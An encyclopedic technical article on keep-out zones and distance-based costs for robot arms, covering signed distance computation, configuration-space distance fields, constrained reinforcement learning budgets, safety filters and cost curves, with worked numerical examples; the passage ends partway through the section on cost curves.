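# Geometric keep-out zones and distance-based workspace costs for robot arms

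## What are keep-out zones and distance costs?

A keep-out zone is a region of space that a robot arm, or a specified part of it, must not enter. A distance cost is a number that grows as the arm gets closer to something it should not touch. Both are based on the distance between the arm and its surroundings, and both let engineers act on a dangerous movement before anything collides. Roboticists have worked with these ideas since the late 1970s, first to steer arms around obstacles, later to keep surgeons' cutting tools inside a planned region, and recently to train and restrain arms controlled by neural networks.

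A robot arm might be told to pick up a bowl from a kitchen table. A wine glass stands slightly to one side of the direct route, and a person is resting a hand near the table's edge. The arm reaches out, its forearm passes one centimetre from the glass, and it lifts the bowl away without breaking anything.

A contact cost for this reach might be 1 whenever the arm touches the glass or the hand, and 0 otherwise. The total here is zero, the same as if the arm had passed thirty centimetres from the glass. A distance cost instead depends on the clearance, which is the smallest gap between the guarded parts of the arm and the hazard at a given moment. The designer sets a safety margin, the clearance below which the cost takes effect. If the margin is five centimetres, the cost starts when the forearm comes that close to the glass, peaks at one centimetre and falls as the arm moves away. The same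 kind of cost applies to the hand, presumably with a wider margin.

The difference between a collision penalty and a distance cost matters when a robot arm learns from them. Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, trained a simulated arm to reach past two pillars, and points out that a penalty for collision alone is the same everywhere outside the obstacle. If each step is also penalized, the best-scoring route is the shortest one that avoids contact, which skims the obstacle's surface. An arm that learns this route can hit a real obstacle that is slightly wider than the one in training. A penalty that begins at a margin around the obstacle encourages the arm to stay further away.

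Contact costs are still in use. *SafeDojo* (2026) describes a training method in which the cost is a network's estimate of the probability that the arm will touch an obstacle at each step. This is better than penalizing only actual contact, because the estimate can rise before the arm touches anything. But the cost still depends on the probability of contact, so when the network correctly predicts that the arm will narrowly miss an obstacle, the cost is close to zero.

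### Spaces, policies and budgets

The workspace is the three-dimensional space that the arm, the glass and the hand share. A configuration is the list of joint angles that fixes where every part of the arm is. For the Franka Emika Panda, a common research arm with seven joints, the list has seven numbers. People draw keep-out zones in the workspace, because that is where the glasses are, but the motors turn joints. Cui, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility Distance Fields for Heterogeneous Constraints in Robot Configuration Space*, stress that the relation between workspace distance and joint movement depends on posture. Moving through five centimetres of clearance may take a large joint movement in one pose and a small one in another, so they prefer to measure clearance in joint angles. The established planning methods that they review measure it in the workspace.

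A policy is the learned rule that maps observations to robot actions. A vision-language-action (VLA) policy takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the bowl", and outputs movement commands. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a probability distribution over the next action, given the instruction and everything the robot has observed so far. Most such policies learn by imitation. People demonstrate tasks, and training adjusts the network until the demonstrated actions become likely. This training objective does not include clearance, so the arm copies whatever distance its demonstrators kept from obstacles, if it learns to keep a distance at all.

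In reinforcement learning, a policy receives a reward for progress on the task, and designers can add a cost, a separate number that measures unsafe behaviour at each step. A simple way to combine them is to multiply the cost by a fixed weight, subtract it from the reward, and maximise the result. Someone then has to choose the weight, which means deciding how many near misses to accept in exchange for completing the task. If the weight is too small, the arm passes too close to the glass, and if it is too large, the arm may never leave its starting position. *SafeDojo* criticises fixed penalties for the same reason, and adds that a trajectory with a high enough reward can stay attractive even when its cost is over the acceptable level.

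Constrained reinforcement learning replaces the weight with a budget:

$$\max_{\pi} \; J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

Here π is the policy, J_R is its average total reward per attempt, J_C is its average total cost per attempt, and d is the budget. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) states the problem in this form, which goes back to Eitan Altman's 1999 work. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) uses a version that allows several costs, each with its own limit, so the glass and the hand could have separate budgets. Its motivating example is an industrial arm that learns to assemble a product while people work nearby.

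Many algorithms solve the problem by bringing back the weight, now called a Lagrange multiplier, and letting it change. It rises while the measured cost is over budget and falls while the cost is under. In *SafeDojo* the policy makes sixteen imagined attempts at a task. Each attempt's cost is the average contact probability over its sixteen riskiest steps, and the budget is 0.2. If the sixteen attempts average 0.3, the multiplier goes up by 0.05 times the excess, or 0.005, and the next update gives slightly more weight to safety.

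J_C is an average, and *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning for robots, notes that an expected budget does not guarantee safety on any individual trajectory. With a budget of 1, a policy whose cost is 0 on nine reaches and 10 on the tenth meets the budget exactly, yet the tenth reach may hit the hand. Discounting, the common practice of giving later steps less weight, also makes a violation near the end of a reach count less than the same violation at the start. The budget also limits only what the cost measures. Hao observes that the cost is usually a collision indicator, in which case the constraint does not involve clearance unless the designer includes it.

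### One geometry, three uses

The same five-centimetre margin around the glass can enter a robot system at different points, and people sometimes misunderstand each other because they have different points in mind.

The first is training. The distance cost shapes the policy while it learns and is not used afterward, so the system doesn't need to measure the distance to the glass when it runs. Hao's policy is an extreme case, since it never receives the positions or sizes of the pillars as input and learns to avoid them only through rewards and penalties. This approach takes little computation at run time and needs no extra sensors, but it depends on how well the learned behavior carries over to tables that differ from the training ones. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) raise this objection in *VLSA* to retraining methods for VLA policies, which they say treat safety as a soft objective.

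A motion planner, by contrast, has a model of the scene and searches for a whole path, so it can penalize candidate paths that pass close to the glass and choose another. The planner in *Batch and Incremental Kinodynamic Motion Planning using Dynamic Factor Graphs* (2020) simplifies the robot's body to a set of spheres and penalizes a path whenever a sphere comes within a threshold distance of an obstacle. A planner can instead treat the threshold as a constraint that every acceptable path must satisfy. A penalty is less strict, and a path with a low penalty may still collide. *One for All, All for One* (2026) applies this kind of clearance penalty to paths that a generative model produces together for several arms, and states that the penalty does not guarantee collision-free motion.

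The third use is a hard limit at run time. A safety filter sits between the policy and the motors, checks each action against the measured geometry and changes the action as little as possible when it would break the limit. If the VLA policy commands the gripper straight at the glass, the filter redirects the gripper around it. Hu and colleagues build their filter on a control barrier function, which limits how fast the remaining clearance may shrink. They prefer this to using a planner, which would discard the policy's interpretation of the instruction. Their mathematical guarantee assumes that the system has found the right obstacle and enclosed all of it in the model, and it covers only the end of the arm, so the elbow could still knock the glass off the table.

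Engineers can combine all three, and there are good reasons to. A policy that already keeps its distance gives a filter less to correct.

### From force fields to budgets

Khatib (1986), in *Real-Time Obstacle Avoidance for Manipulators and Mobile Robots*, gave the field its founding image: "The manipulator moves in a field of forces." The goal attracts the end of the arm and obstacles repel its parts. Until then researchers had mostly treated collision avoidance as a planning problem. A slow program worked out a safe path, and the fast controller underneath simply followed it. Khatib put the avoidance into the fast controller, so that the arm could react to things that moved. (The first version dates from 1978, on an arm in Montpellier.)

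The repulsion grows without limit as the arm nears a surface and is zero beyond a chosen distance, so a glass at the far end of the table has no effect. Khatib noted that this distance should depend on how fast the arm is moving and how hard it can brake. To protect the whole arm, the controller finds the point on each link nearest the obstacle and applies the repulsion there. Khatib demonstrated the method on a PUMA 560, an industrial arm, with a camera tracking moving obstacles and a control loop running 225 times a second.

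The main flaw, which Khatib acknowledged, is that attraction and repulsion can cancel. If the glass is exactly between the gripper and the bowl, the arm may stop in front of the glass and stay there, avoiding a collision but never reaching the bowl. Local fixes can free it, but the controller uses only nearby information, so the problem recurs in cluttered scenes.

A second line of work started from human operators. Rosenberg (1992), in *The Use of Virtual Fixtures as Perceptual Overlays to Enhance Operator Performance*, studied people who control a distant arm and feel forces through their controls. A ruler makes it easier to draw a straight line and also stops a slipping knife. Software could give the same help by simulating a surface that the operator feels through the controls. Rosenberg imagined a virtual pane of glass passing through a patient's body that would stop a surgeon's scalpel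 at a set depth. In the experiment, eight people in an exoskeleton steered a robot arm to put pegs in holes, and the best combinations of simulated surfaces and sounds improved their performance by up to 70 percent.

Abbott, Marayong and Okamura (2007), in *Haptic Virtual Fixtures for Robot-Assisted Manipulation*, later divided these aids into guidance fixtures, which help a tool along a path, and forbidden-region fixtures, which are keep-out zones. They describe two ways to build a forbidden-region fixture. One is a soft penalty, in which a simulated spring pushes back in proportion to how far the tool has entered the region, so the tool must intrude slightly before it meets any resistance. The other is a hard limit, which works on a robot whose controller sets its velocity directly, because the controller can leave out any motion into the region. Both approaches existed well before anyone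 trained a neural network to choose between them.

Surgeons adopted the idea for operating on bone. According to the review *Orthopedic surgical robotic systems in knee arthroplasty*, the ACROBOT knee-surgery robot confines the cutting tool to an area that the surgical team defines beforehand and intervenes when the tool strays. The NAVIO, a handheld cutter described in *Real-time active constraint generation and enforcement for surgical tools*, slows or blocks its burr at the boundary. Bone suits fixed zones because it keeps its shape. The *robot assisted neurosurgery* page from the Imperial College London laboratory that developed ACROBOT contrasts bone with soft tissue, which shifts and deforms during the operation. A kitchen table is closer to the soft-tissue case, since hands move and people put glasses down in new places. One response is to rebuild the zone continuously from a depth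 camera, as *Forbidden region virtual fixtures from streaming point clouds* proposes for a remotely operated surgical robot.

Planning, meanwhile, took up distance as a price. *Motion planning in high-dimensional spaces* (2018) credits a method called CHOMP (Covariant Hamiltonian Optimization for Motion Planning) with reviving interest in trajectory optimisation, which starts from a complete path and bends it until its total cost stops falling. *Log-GPIS-MOP* (2022) writes the CHOMP objective, for a robot whose position at time t is x(t), as

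$$\int_0^T \left( \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \dot{x}(t) \rVert^2 + \lambda\, c(x(t))\,\lVert \dot{x}(t) \rVert \right) dt$$

The first term favours smooth motion. The second multiplies a collision penalty c, which depends on position, by the robot's speed, and λ sets how much avoidance counts against smoothness. An arm that passes the glass twice as fast spends half as long there, so multiplying by speed keeps the obstacle term the same, and the planner cannot lower it by hurrying along a risky path. For the same reason, this term penalises a fast pass by the person's hand no more than a slow one, whereas Khatib had wanted the distance to depend on speed.

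Constrained learning came to VLA policies only recently. In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained one under cost budgets, with a cost of 1 for each step that breaks a safety rule and 0 for any other step. As that cost and the contact probability in *SafeDojo* show, the newest methods keep the budget but largely drop the distance. At least part of the reason is practical. *SafeDojo* argues that run-time barrier methods are impractical for robots in open-ended settings because they need precise geometric models and calibrated cameras. A simulator can report a collision as a yes or no, but calculating a clearance requires the shape and position of the arm, the glass and the hand at every moment.

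## How is the distance between an arm and its surroundings computed?

To calculate a clearance, a computer needs shapes for the arm and for everything the arm might hit. Arm links have curved housings and trailing cables, and a wine glass has a thin stem under a wide bowl. Engineers usually enclose such objects in simpler shapes, because the distance between two simple shapes takes little arithmetic to compute. The enclosing shape is bigger than the object, so it also rules out some free space.

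### Shapes for the arm and the hazard

Suppose the forearm is a cylinder 40 cm long and 12 cm across, with a volume of about 4.5 litres. The table compares the common shapes, each fitted as tightly as possible around this cylinder. The last column gives the shape's volume divided by the cylinder's, so any excess over 1 represents free space that the shape wrongly rules out.

| Shape | How to compute a distance | Relative volume |
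|---|---|---|
| One sphere | Distance between centres, minus the radii | 8.4 |
| Axis-aligned box | Compare coordinates | 1.3 to 7.9, depending on tilt |
| Oriented box | Rotate into the box's frame, then compare coordinates | 1.3 |
| Ellipsoid | Solve an equation by repeated approximation | 1.7 |
| Capsule | Closest points of two line segments, minus the radii | 1.2 |
| Row of five spheres | The sphere calculation, five times | 1.4 |
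| Triangle mesh | Search over convex pieces | About 1 |

The edges of an axis-aligned box stay parallel to the axes of the workspace, so the box has to grow when the link tilts. An oriented box turns with the link. A capsule is a cylinder with rounded ends, or equivalently every point within a fixed distance of a line segment. It suits robot links well because most are long and round.

The shapes also differ in where they add extra space. The single sphere extends almost 15 cm beyond each side of the forearm, so an arm modelled this way could not pass even 10 cm from the glass. The ellipsoid fits the sides closely but extends more than 14 cm beyond each end.

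*Geometry-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Collision Avoidance via Bernstein Polynomial Approximations* (Jo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that one big sphere or ellipsoid makes the robot too cautious, while many small ones fit well but give the controller more constraints to satisfy. An arm with seven links in a scene with 36 objects already has 252 pairs to check. Collision software usually reduces the work by comparing axis-aligned boxes first, which takes very little computation, and running the slower calculation only for pairs whose boxes come close.

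Some tasks leave too little clearance for loose-fitting approximations of objects. *Safety-Critical Manipulation for Collision-Free Food Preparation* (Singletary, Guffey and colleagues, 2022) describes an arm that moves baskets in and out of industrial fryers, often with less than a few centimetres to spare. It models the kitchen as 36 meshes, each with tens to hundreds of triangles. One call to the safety filter, including the distance calculation, took 2 milliseconds on average on a desktop processor, so detailed shapes are practical at run time, at least when somebody has modelled the kitchen in advance.

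The standard distance algorithms assume convex shapes, which have no dents or holes. The convex shape around a hollow object, such as a mixing bowl, includes the space inside it, so a keep-out zone based on that shape would prevent an arm from putting an egg in the bowl. The usual remedy is to split the bowl into several convex pieces.

### Signed distance

The ordinary distance between two bodies is the smallest gap between any point on one and any point on the other. It is zero when they touch, and it stays at zero however deeply they overlap. Signed distance adds the missing information:

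$$\mathrm{sd}(A,B) = \mathrm{distance}(A,B) - \mathrm{penetration}(A,B)$$

Penetration is the length of the shortest shift that would separate the two bodies. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2025) use this definition in *Optimization-free Smooth Control Barrier Function for Polygonal Collision Avoidance*. Distance and penetration are never both above zero.

A sphere and a box make a good example, because the whole calculation fits in a few lines. Put the wine glass in a box 10 cm wide, 10 cm deep and 20 cm tall, with the origin at the centre of the box. A sphere of radius 4 cm covers the end of the arm, and its centre is at (8, 9, 4). First, subtract half the box's size from each coordinate (ignoring the coordinate's sign):

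$$(8-5,\; 9-5,\; 4-10) = (3,\; 4,\; -6)$$

The negative entry means that the centre's height is between the bottom and top of the box, so height adds nothing to the gap and the entry is set to zero. The length of (3, 4, 0) is 5, so the centre is 5 cm from the box, and subtracting the radius leaves a clearance of 1 cm. The closest point of the box is (5, 5, 4), on one of its vertical edges.

If the sphere's centre is instead at (4, 1, 4), inside the box, the subtraction gives three negative entries, (−1, −4, −6). The entry closest to zero identifies the nearest face, which is 1 cm away, so the signed distance of the centre is −1 cm. Subtracting the sphere's 4 cm radius gives a signed distance of −5 cm for the sphere. Sliding the sphere 5 cm in the x direction would just free it.

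The ordinary distance is 0 at this second position and at positions slightly to either side, so a controller could not find a direction in which it increases. The signed distance is −5 cm and rises as the sphere moves toward the nearest face, so the controller can steer the arm out. Singletary and colleagues chose signed distance for this reason.

An arm can be inside a forbidden shape without touching anything, because the shapes are usually larger than the objects they represent and people often add padding. Overlap can also appear suddenly when someone puts a glass down next to a stationary arm, or when a new camera image shifts an obstacle's estimated position by a centimetre. In all these cases, the arm needs a way back out of the shape.

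For convex meshes and other convex shapes, the usual method uses the Minkowski difference, which is the shape formed by subtracting every point of one body from every point of the other. If the bodies share a point, one of the differences is zero, so this shape contains the origin. The signed distance between the bodies is the distance from the origin to the shape's surface, negative if the origin is inside. The Gilbert–Johnson–Keerthi algorithm (GJK) finds this distance when the bodies are apart, by testing a few corners at a time and moving toward the origin. The expanding polytope algorithm (EPA) finds it when they overlap.

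A single formula covers both cases:

$$\mathrm{sd}(A,B) = \max_{\lVert n \rVert = 1} \; \min_{a \in A,\, b \in B} \; n \cdot (a-b)$$

For each direction n, the inner part measures the gap between the bodies along n, where a negative value is an overlap. The outer part gives the direction with the largest gap or, if there is no gap in any direction, the smallest overlap.

### Distances from a depth camera

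When a robot has no mesh of its surroundings, as in most kitchens, it can build a signed distance field (SDF) of the scene from depth images, in which each pixel records the distance to the nearest surface along its line of sight. Voxblox is one system that does this while the robot moves.

The computer divides the workspace into small cubes, called voxels, and finds the camera pixel that covers each one. If a voxel is 82 cm from the camera and the pixel shows a surface at 80 cm, the voxel lies about 2 cm behind the surface, and its value from this image is −2 cm. A voxel at 77 cm gets +3 cm. Depth readings are noisy, so the computer averages each voxel's values over many images. If three earlier images gave the first voxel an average of −1.6 cm, the new reading changes it to −1.7 cm.

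These values measure distance along the camera's line of sight, which overestimates the distance to a slanted surface. The computer therefore keeps them only in a thin band around each surface. It then works outward from the band, estimating each voxel's distance to the nearest surface from its neighbours' distances, until it has covered the whole grid.

Once the distance field is built, looking up a clearance is quick. If spheres cover the arm, the computer reads the field at each sphere's centre, interpolating between voxels, and subtracts the sphere's radius. The smallest result is the arm's clearance. The lookup time does not depend on how many objects are on the table, which is the method's main advantage.

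The grid spacing limits the accuracy. Reducing it from 1 cm to 5 mm raises the number of voxels in a cubic metre from one million to eight million. A glass stem thinner than a voxel can disappear in the averaging, and the camera may not register clear glass at all. The camera also can't see behind objects, so someone has to decide whether unseen space counts as free. The arm itself appears in the camera's images, and the software has to remove those pixels or the arm will seem to be in collision with itself.

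### A distance field around the arm

A signed distance field (SDF) can also be defined around the arm. *Configuration Space Distance Fields for Manipulation Planning* (Li, Chi and colleagues, 2024) defines a robot SDF as a function f(p, q) that gives the signed distance from any point p in the workspace to the surface of the arm in configuration q. Obstacles can then be represented as points from a depth camera. Evaluating the function at each point and taking the minimum gives the distance between the arm and the obstacles, and no grid has to be rebuilt when an obstacle moves.

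One way to construct such a function is to compute a separate distance field for each link once, in coordinates fixed to that link, which works because each link is rigid. At run time, the computer uses the joint angles to convert p into each link's coordinates, evaluates each field there, and takes the smallest distance. Another way is to train a neural network to output the distance directly from p and q.

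A field for one link could be a large table of numbers, but a polynomial is more compact and has smooth derivatives. Jo and colleagues use Bernstein polynomials, a set of smooth bump-shaped functions, and write the distance as a weighted sum of them:

$$\hat{S}(p) = \sum_i w_i \, \Psi_i(p)$$

With eight functions along each of the three axes, there are 8³ = 512 weights. The computer finds them by sampling many points, calculating the true distance at each and solving a least-squares problem. Jo and colleagues tested this in simulations of mobile robots, not arms, but the robot field that Li and colleagues use also combines basis functions with the chain of links.

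Polynomials and networks only approximate the distance, and least squares penalizes overestimates and underestimates equally, even though overestimates are much more dangerous. The safety margin therefore has to cover the largest error in the field, which can't be determined from the average error. *Neural Configuration-Space Barriers for Manipulation Planning and Control* (Long, Lee and colleagues, 2025) addresses this in the controller, which allows for errors in both the network and the camera's points when it chooses a movement.

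### How joint movements change the distance

A controller also needs the rate at which the distance changes as each joint turns. Together, these rates form the gradient of the distance with respect to the joint angles.

Let a be the closest point on the arm, b the closest point on the glass, and n the unit vector pointing from b to a. While the two are apart, the clearance is

$$h = n \cdot (a - b)$$

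When the joints turn at speeds $\dot q$, the point of the arm at a moves with velocity $J_a \dot q$. The matrix J_a, the Jacobian of that point, lists how far and in which direction the point moves per radian of each joint. The glass is standing still, so only the part of this velocity along n changes the gap:

$$\dot h = n^\top J_a \, \dot q, \qquad \text{and so} \qquad \frac{\partial h}{\partial q} = n^\top J_a$$

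The derivation leaves out two effects. As the arm moves, the closest points slide along the two surfaces, and n turns slightly. Where the surfaces are smooth, the sliding is parallel to them and therefore perpendicular to n, so it does not change the gap to first order. The turning of n is also perpendicular to n, while a − b points along n, so this contributes nothing either. (If the hazard is a moving hand, the hand's own velocity along n has to be subtracted.)

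In the sphere-and-box example, n is (0.6, 0.8, 0). Suppose the arm has a vertical base joint 40 cm from the closest point, in the negative x direction, and a vertical elbow joint 20 cm from it, in the positive y direction. Turning the base joint anticlockwise moves the closest point by (0, 40, 0) cm per radian, and turning the elbow the same way moves it by (20, 0, 0). The gradient is therefore

$$(0.8 \times 40,\; 0.6 \times 20) = (32,\; 12) \text{ cm per radian}$$

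With 1 cm of clearance, the base joint can turn about 1.8 degrees clockwise before the sphere hits the box. The elbow alone could turn almost 5 degrees.

The arm can also collide with itself. In that case both closest points move, and the gradient becomes $n^\top(J_a - J_b)$. The software also needs a list of which links to compare, since neighbouring links always touch at the joint between them. Cui and colleagues found that skipping neighbours was not enough on a UR5e, a common six-joint industrial arm, because the collision shapes of some links two joints apart touched in every posture. They sampled random postures and removed the pairs that were always in contact from the list.

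### Where the gradient jumps

The gradient formula assumes a single closest point that moves smoothly. Suppose a box-shaped forearm 40 cm long is parallel to a flat surface 3 cm below it and pivots at a joint 10 cm behind its near end. If the forearm tips down slightly, the closest point is at the far end, 50 cm from the joint, and the gradient is 50 cm per radian. If it tips up slightly, the closest point is at the near end, and the gradient is 10 cm per radian. The gradient therefore differs by a factor of five between two positions with almost the same clearance.

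If a controller lets the gap close at no more than 5 cm per second, the joint may turn at up to 0.1 radians per second in the first case and 0.5 in the second. When the forearm tilts slightly back and forth around level, the permitted speed can switch between these two values many times a second.

Bartelt, Kaypak and colleagues (2026), in *Hölder Signed Distance*, tested a real Franka Emika Panda that had to reach into a corridor made of three boxes. They modelled the links as boxes too, so nearly parallel faces were common. The closest point jumped from one side of a box to the other between two snapshots taken 40 milliseconds apart, and the speed command for the last joint chattered.

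The nearest obstacle can also switch. Halfway between two glasses, the nearest one changes from the left glass to the right glass, and the gradient reverses direction. A controller that pushes the arm away from both glasses pushes it toward this halfway line, so the arm may spend a lot of time there, even though such configurations have zero total volume among all possible ones.

Singletary and colleagues kept the exact distance and used $n^\top J_a$ as a continuous approximation to its gradient. They treated what this leaves out as a bounded disturbance and tightened the safety condition to allow for the worst case. Dai, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Navigation and Obstacle Avoidance Using Differentiable Optimization Based Control Barrier Functions*, object that this bound is loose and makes the robot avoid safe space.

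Their own alternative replaces distance with the factor by which both shapes must be scaled about their centres so that they just touch. A factor above 1 means that the shapes are apart, and a factor of 1 or less means that they touch or overlap. The factor changes smoothly for suitably rounded shapes, which they proved when both are strongly convex but only conjecture when one has flat faces. Because the factor is not a length, a rule such as "stay 5 cm from the hand" needs a different threshold for each pair of shapes. For example, two spheres with radii of 4 and 6 cm and a gap of 1 cm have a factor of 1.1, while two spheres ten times larger with the same gap have a factor of 1.01.

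Other substitutes keep the units of length and smooth out the switching. The exact formula contains a maximum and a minimum, and the jumps occur where two candidates tie. Bartelt and colleagues replace the minimum of two positive numbers x and y with

$$\left(x^{-(\gamma+1)} + y^{-(\gamma+1)}\right)^{-1/(\gamma+1)}$$

where γ sets how many times the result can be differentiated. With γ = 2, candidates of 3 and 10 cm give 2.97 cm, very close to the true minimum. Candidates of 3 and 3 cm give 2.38 cm. The formula blends the two when they are close, at the price of understating the distance. After similar changes to the rest of the calculation, the result is signed and smooth, and a positive value guarantees that the bodies are apart.

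On the Panda this removed the chatter, though the two runs being compared also differed in padding and margins. The main drawback is speed. The calculation took up to about 5 milliseconds per pair on an ordinary processor, about 500 times as long as computing the exact distance, because the work grows with the cube of the number of corners. A graphics card made it up to 13 times faster for the simplest shapes.

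The smoothed distance can also indicate a collision where there is none. Across 500,000 random placements of simple solids, this happened in about 0.7 percent of cases with a true gap above 0.1 mm. False collisions would probably be more common in a fryer station, where the arm is always a few centimetres from something, because many of the random placements were presumably far apart.

Wu and colleagues instead smooth the maximum and minimum with logarithms and exponentials, and can bound the error in advance. A parameter κ controls the sharpness. For two rectangles, with the offset set to keep the result from exceeding the true distance, smoothing lowers the value by at most 3.47/κ. Keeping this reduction below 1 cm requires a κ of about 350 per metre. The method only covers flat polygons so far. Extending it to three dimensions is harder because pairs of edges create many more directions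 to check.

Modeling the arm as spheres and capsules avoids much of this trouble, because round surfaces rarely have two closest points at once, though the nearest obstacle can still change as the arm moves. So rounded shapes may well be the better choice even where a mesh would fit more closely.

### Measuring the distance in joint angles

Workspace clearance is only loosely tied to joint movement. For postures of a UR5e, Cui and colleagues calculated how much joint movement the arm needs to shift its end by a given amount, and compared the direction that needs the most with the direction that needs the least. The median ratio was 17.8, and the largest was about 50,000, in a posture where the arm could barely move in one direction.

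Li and colleagues propose measuring the distance in joint angles from the start. Their configuration-space distance is the smallest joint movement that would bring the arm into contact with a point p:

$$f_c(p,q) = \min_{q'} \lVert q - q' \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(p,q') = 0$$

Here q′ ranges over all configurations in which some part of the arm touches p, and the result is in radians. In the two-joint example, the gradient (32, 12) has a length of about 34 cm per radian, so a gap of 1 cm corresponds to roughly 0.03 radians. The same gap would give a different estimate in another posture, but the configuration-space distance accounts for posture by definition. It also gives a minimum time to contact. If the combined joint speed can't exceed 1 radian per second, an arm at a distance of 0.3 radians will take at least 0.3 seconds to reach a stationary object.

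The gradient of the configuration-space distance also has length 1 wherever it exists, while the workspace gradient can be zero even when an object is near. Chi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Dynamic Motion Generation in Configuration Space Using Differentiable Distance Fields*, give the example of an arm stretched out in line with an object. Every joint moves the arm sideways, so no small movement changes the gap and the workspace gradient is zero. A controller that relies on this gradient doesn't react to the object, and by the time the gradient is nonzero again, the arm may be too close to avoid it. The configuration-space gradient can still jump where two touching configurations are equally near.

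Computing this distance is harder because the touching configurations are not known in advance. Li and colleagues divide the workspace into a grid. For each grid point, they start from many configurations, adjust the joint angles until some part of the arm touches the point, and store the resulting configurations. This search can take 1 to 10 seconds, which is too long for a moving robot, so they do it beforehand. At run time, the computer looks up the grid points that obstacles occupy and finds the stored configuration nearest to the arm's current one. It counts only the joints before the touching link, since turning the wrist doesn't affect a collision at the forearm. A neural network can replace the stored table.

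The stored table contains a finite sample of touching configurations, so the true nearest one may be missing. Cui and colleagues point out that, in their own training data, this can only make the computed distance too large, which is unsafe. They also tested the accuracy of a trained network, for which one step along the gradient should in principle bring the arm exactly into contact. With the network for external obstacles, one step ended within 3 cm of contact 67 percent of the time, and three steps did so 91 percent of the time. When obstacles moved, the network's output had the wrong sign in 1.6 percent of cases, confusing free configurations with colliding ones.

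Configuration-space distance is undefined when no joint movement could bring the arm into contact with an obstacle. If a person's hand is 2 cm beyond the arm's full reach, for example, the workspace distance is still 2 cm, and the hand can move closer. Safety rules for people also usually specify a length. It seems sensible to state the margin in centimetres and to use configuration-space distance where the controller has to decide how to move.

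### Links and carried objects

As in Khatib's controller, every link needs its own distance, and the smallest one is the clearance. Software that measures only from the gripper may give 20 cm while the forearm passes the glass at 1 cm. The gradient must use the Jacobian of the closest point on the nearest link, because the joints beyond that link do not move that point.

The distance computation also has to include whatever the gripper is holding. An arm carrying a knife with a 20 cm blade can have 15 cm of clearance at the gripper while the tip is touching somebody. Once the gripper closes, the knife moves like an extra link, so the software can attach the knife's shape to the gripper and include it when finding the minimum distance. Because the tip is further from the joints than the gripper is, a small rotation can move the tip further than the gripper.

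The software also has to change its list of obstacles at the right moment. The arm must avoid the knife before the grasp, but the gripper has to touch it during the grasp. If the knife stayed on the list, the clearance would be zero and a filter might stop the gripper from closing. In the fryer kitchen, Singletary and colleagues stopped treating the basket as an obstacle while the arm gripped it, and the fryer while the arm hung a basket up. The recorded signed distance jumps at these moments, although nothing has moved suddenly. A robot that picks up unfamiliar objects also has to work out the shape of each one, and the gripper's fingers hide part of that shape.

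## How is a distance turned into a cost?

Before a planner or training algorithm can use clearance, designers have to choose a cost curve, the function that converts the clearance at each step into a number. In choosing it, they decide how much worse a clearance of 1 cm is than one of 4 cm. They also decide, sometimes without noticing, whether a brief close pass is worse than a long one at a moderate distance.

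### Six cost curves

Let h be the clearance and m the safety margin. The table gives six curves, all zero when h is above m. The numbers are for m = 5 cm, and the slope is how much the cost falls per extra centimetre of clearance.

| Cost curve | Formula | Cost at 4 cm | Cost at 1 cm | Slope at 4 cm | Slope at 1 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penetration indicator | 1 if h < 0, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
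| Margin indicator | 1 if h < m | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Linear hinge | (m − h)/m | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Squared hinge | ((m − h)/m)² | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Inverse-distance potential | ½(m/h − 1)² | 0.03 | 8 | 0.08 | 20 |
| Logarithmic barrier | ln(m/h) | 0.22 | 1.61 | 0.25 | 1 |

The two indicators are flat except at a single jump, so they give no direction to a planner that improves a path by following the slope of the cost. Sampling planners don't need a slope because they only compare the total costs of many candidate paths. Hurova, Dan and colleagues (2025) plan this way for a two-armed robot in *Sampling-Based Optimization with Parallelized Physics Simulator for Bimanual Manipulation*, and they call the penetration indicator the conventional collision cost. *PISTO* (2026) describes another sampling planner, and uses a fixed collision penalty in one set of experiments and a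 squared hinge in others.

Reinforcement learning also compares attempts, so an indicator can train a policy. But the penetration indicator, like any contact cost, does not penalize near misses. The margin indicator takes effect earlier, but it has the same value at 4.9 cm and 0.1 cm. If an arm has to enter the margin to reach the bowl, the indicator therefore penalizes it no more for going deep into the margin than for staying near the edge.

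The linear hinge is the simplest curve with a usable slope. *CHOMP* (Ratliff, Zucker and Bagnell, 2009), which introduced the planner of that name, gives it as max(m − h, 0), which is a length. Dividing by m, as in the table, makes it a dimensionless number that reaches 1 at contact. Its slope is the same everywhere inside the margin and the obstacle, so the push starts abruptly at the edge of the margin and never gets stronger.

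Squaring the hinge removes the sudden start. The slope is zero at the edge and grows as the gap closes, which also means that the push is weak over the outer part of the margin. Published versions differ mainly in what happens once the bodies overlap. The smoother of the two CHOMP curves is quadratic inside the margin and linear inside the obstacle:

$$c(h) = \begin{cases} \tfrac{m}{2} - h & \text{if } h < 0 \\[2pt] \tfrac{1}{2m}(h-m)^2 & \text{if } 0 \le h \le m \\[2pt] 0 & \text{if } h > m \end{cases}$$

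At contact both pieces have the value m/2 and a slope of 1, so they join without a kink. Hao uses a squared hinge with an 8 cm margin that stops rising at the surface. The cost is 1 everywhere inside a pillar, and the separate collision penalty is also constant there, so neither has a slope that leads out. *Bayes Net based highbrid Monte Carlo Optimization for Redundant Manipulator* (2023) uses a cost that is quadratic inside the margin and infinite for any overlap. An infinite cost can rule out a path but doesn't help repair it. Ratliff and colleagues needed a cost that helps with repair, because CHOMP can start from a path that runs through an obstacle.

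The last two curves grow without limit as the clearance approaches zero. Khatib's repulsive field has the inverse-distance shape. In *Safe Obstacle-Free Guidance of Space Manipulators in Debris Removal Missions*, Lam and Chhabra (2025) apply the formula in the table to the arm's manipulability instead of clearance. Manipulability measures how far the arm is from a posture where its end can no longer move in some direction. They warn that the field "will explode" at zero. The logarithmic barrier, which is standard in numerical optimisation, rises much more slowly, adding only 0.69 each time the clearance halves.

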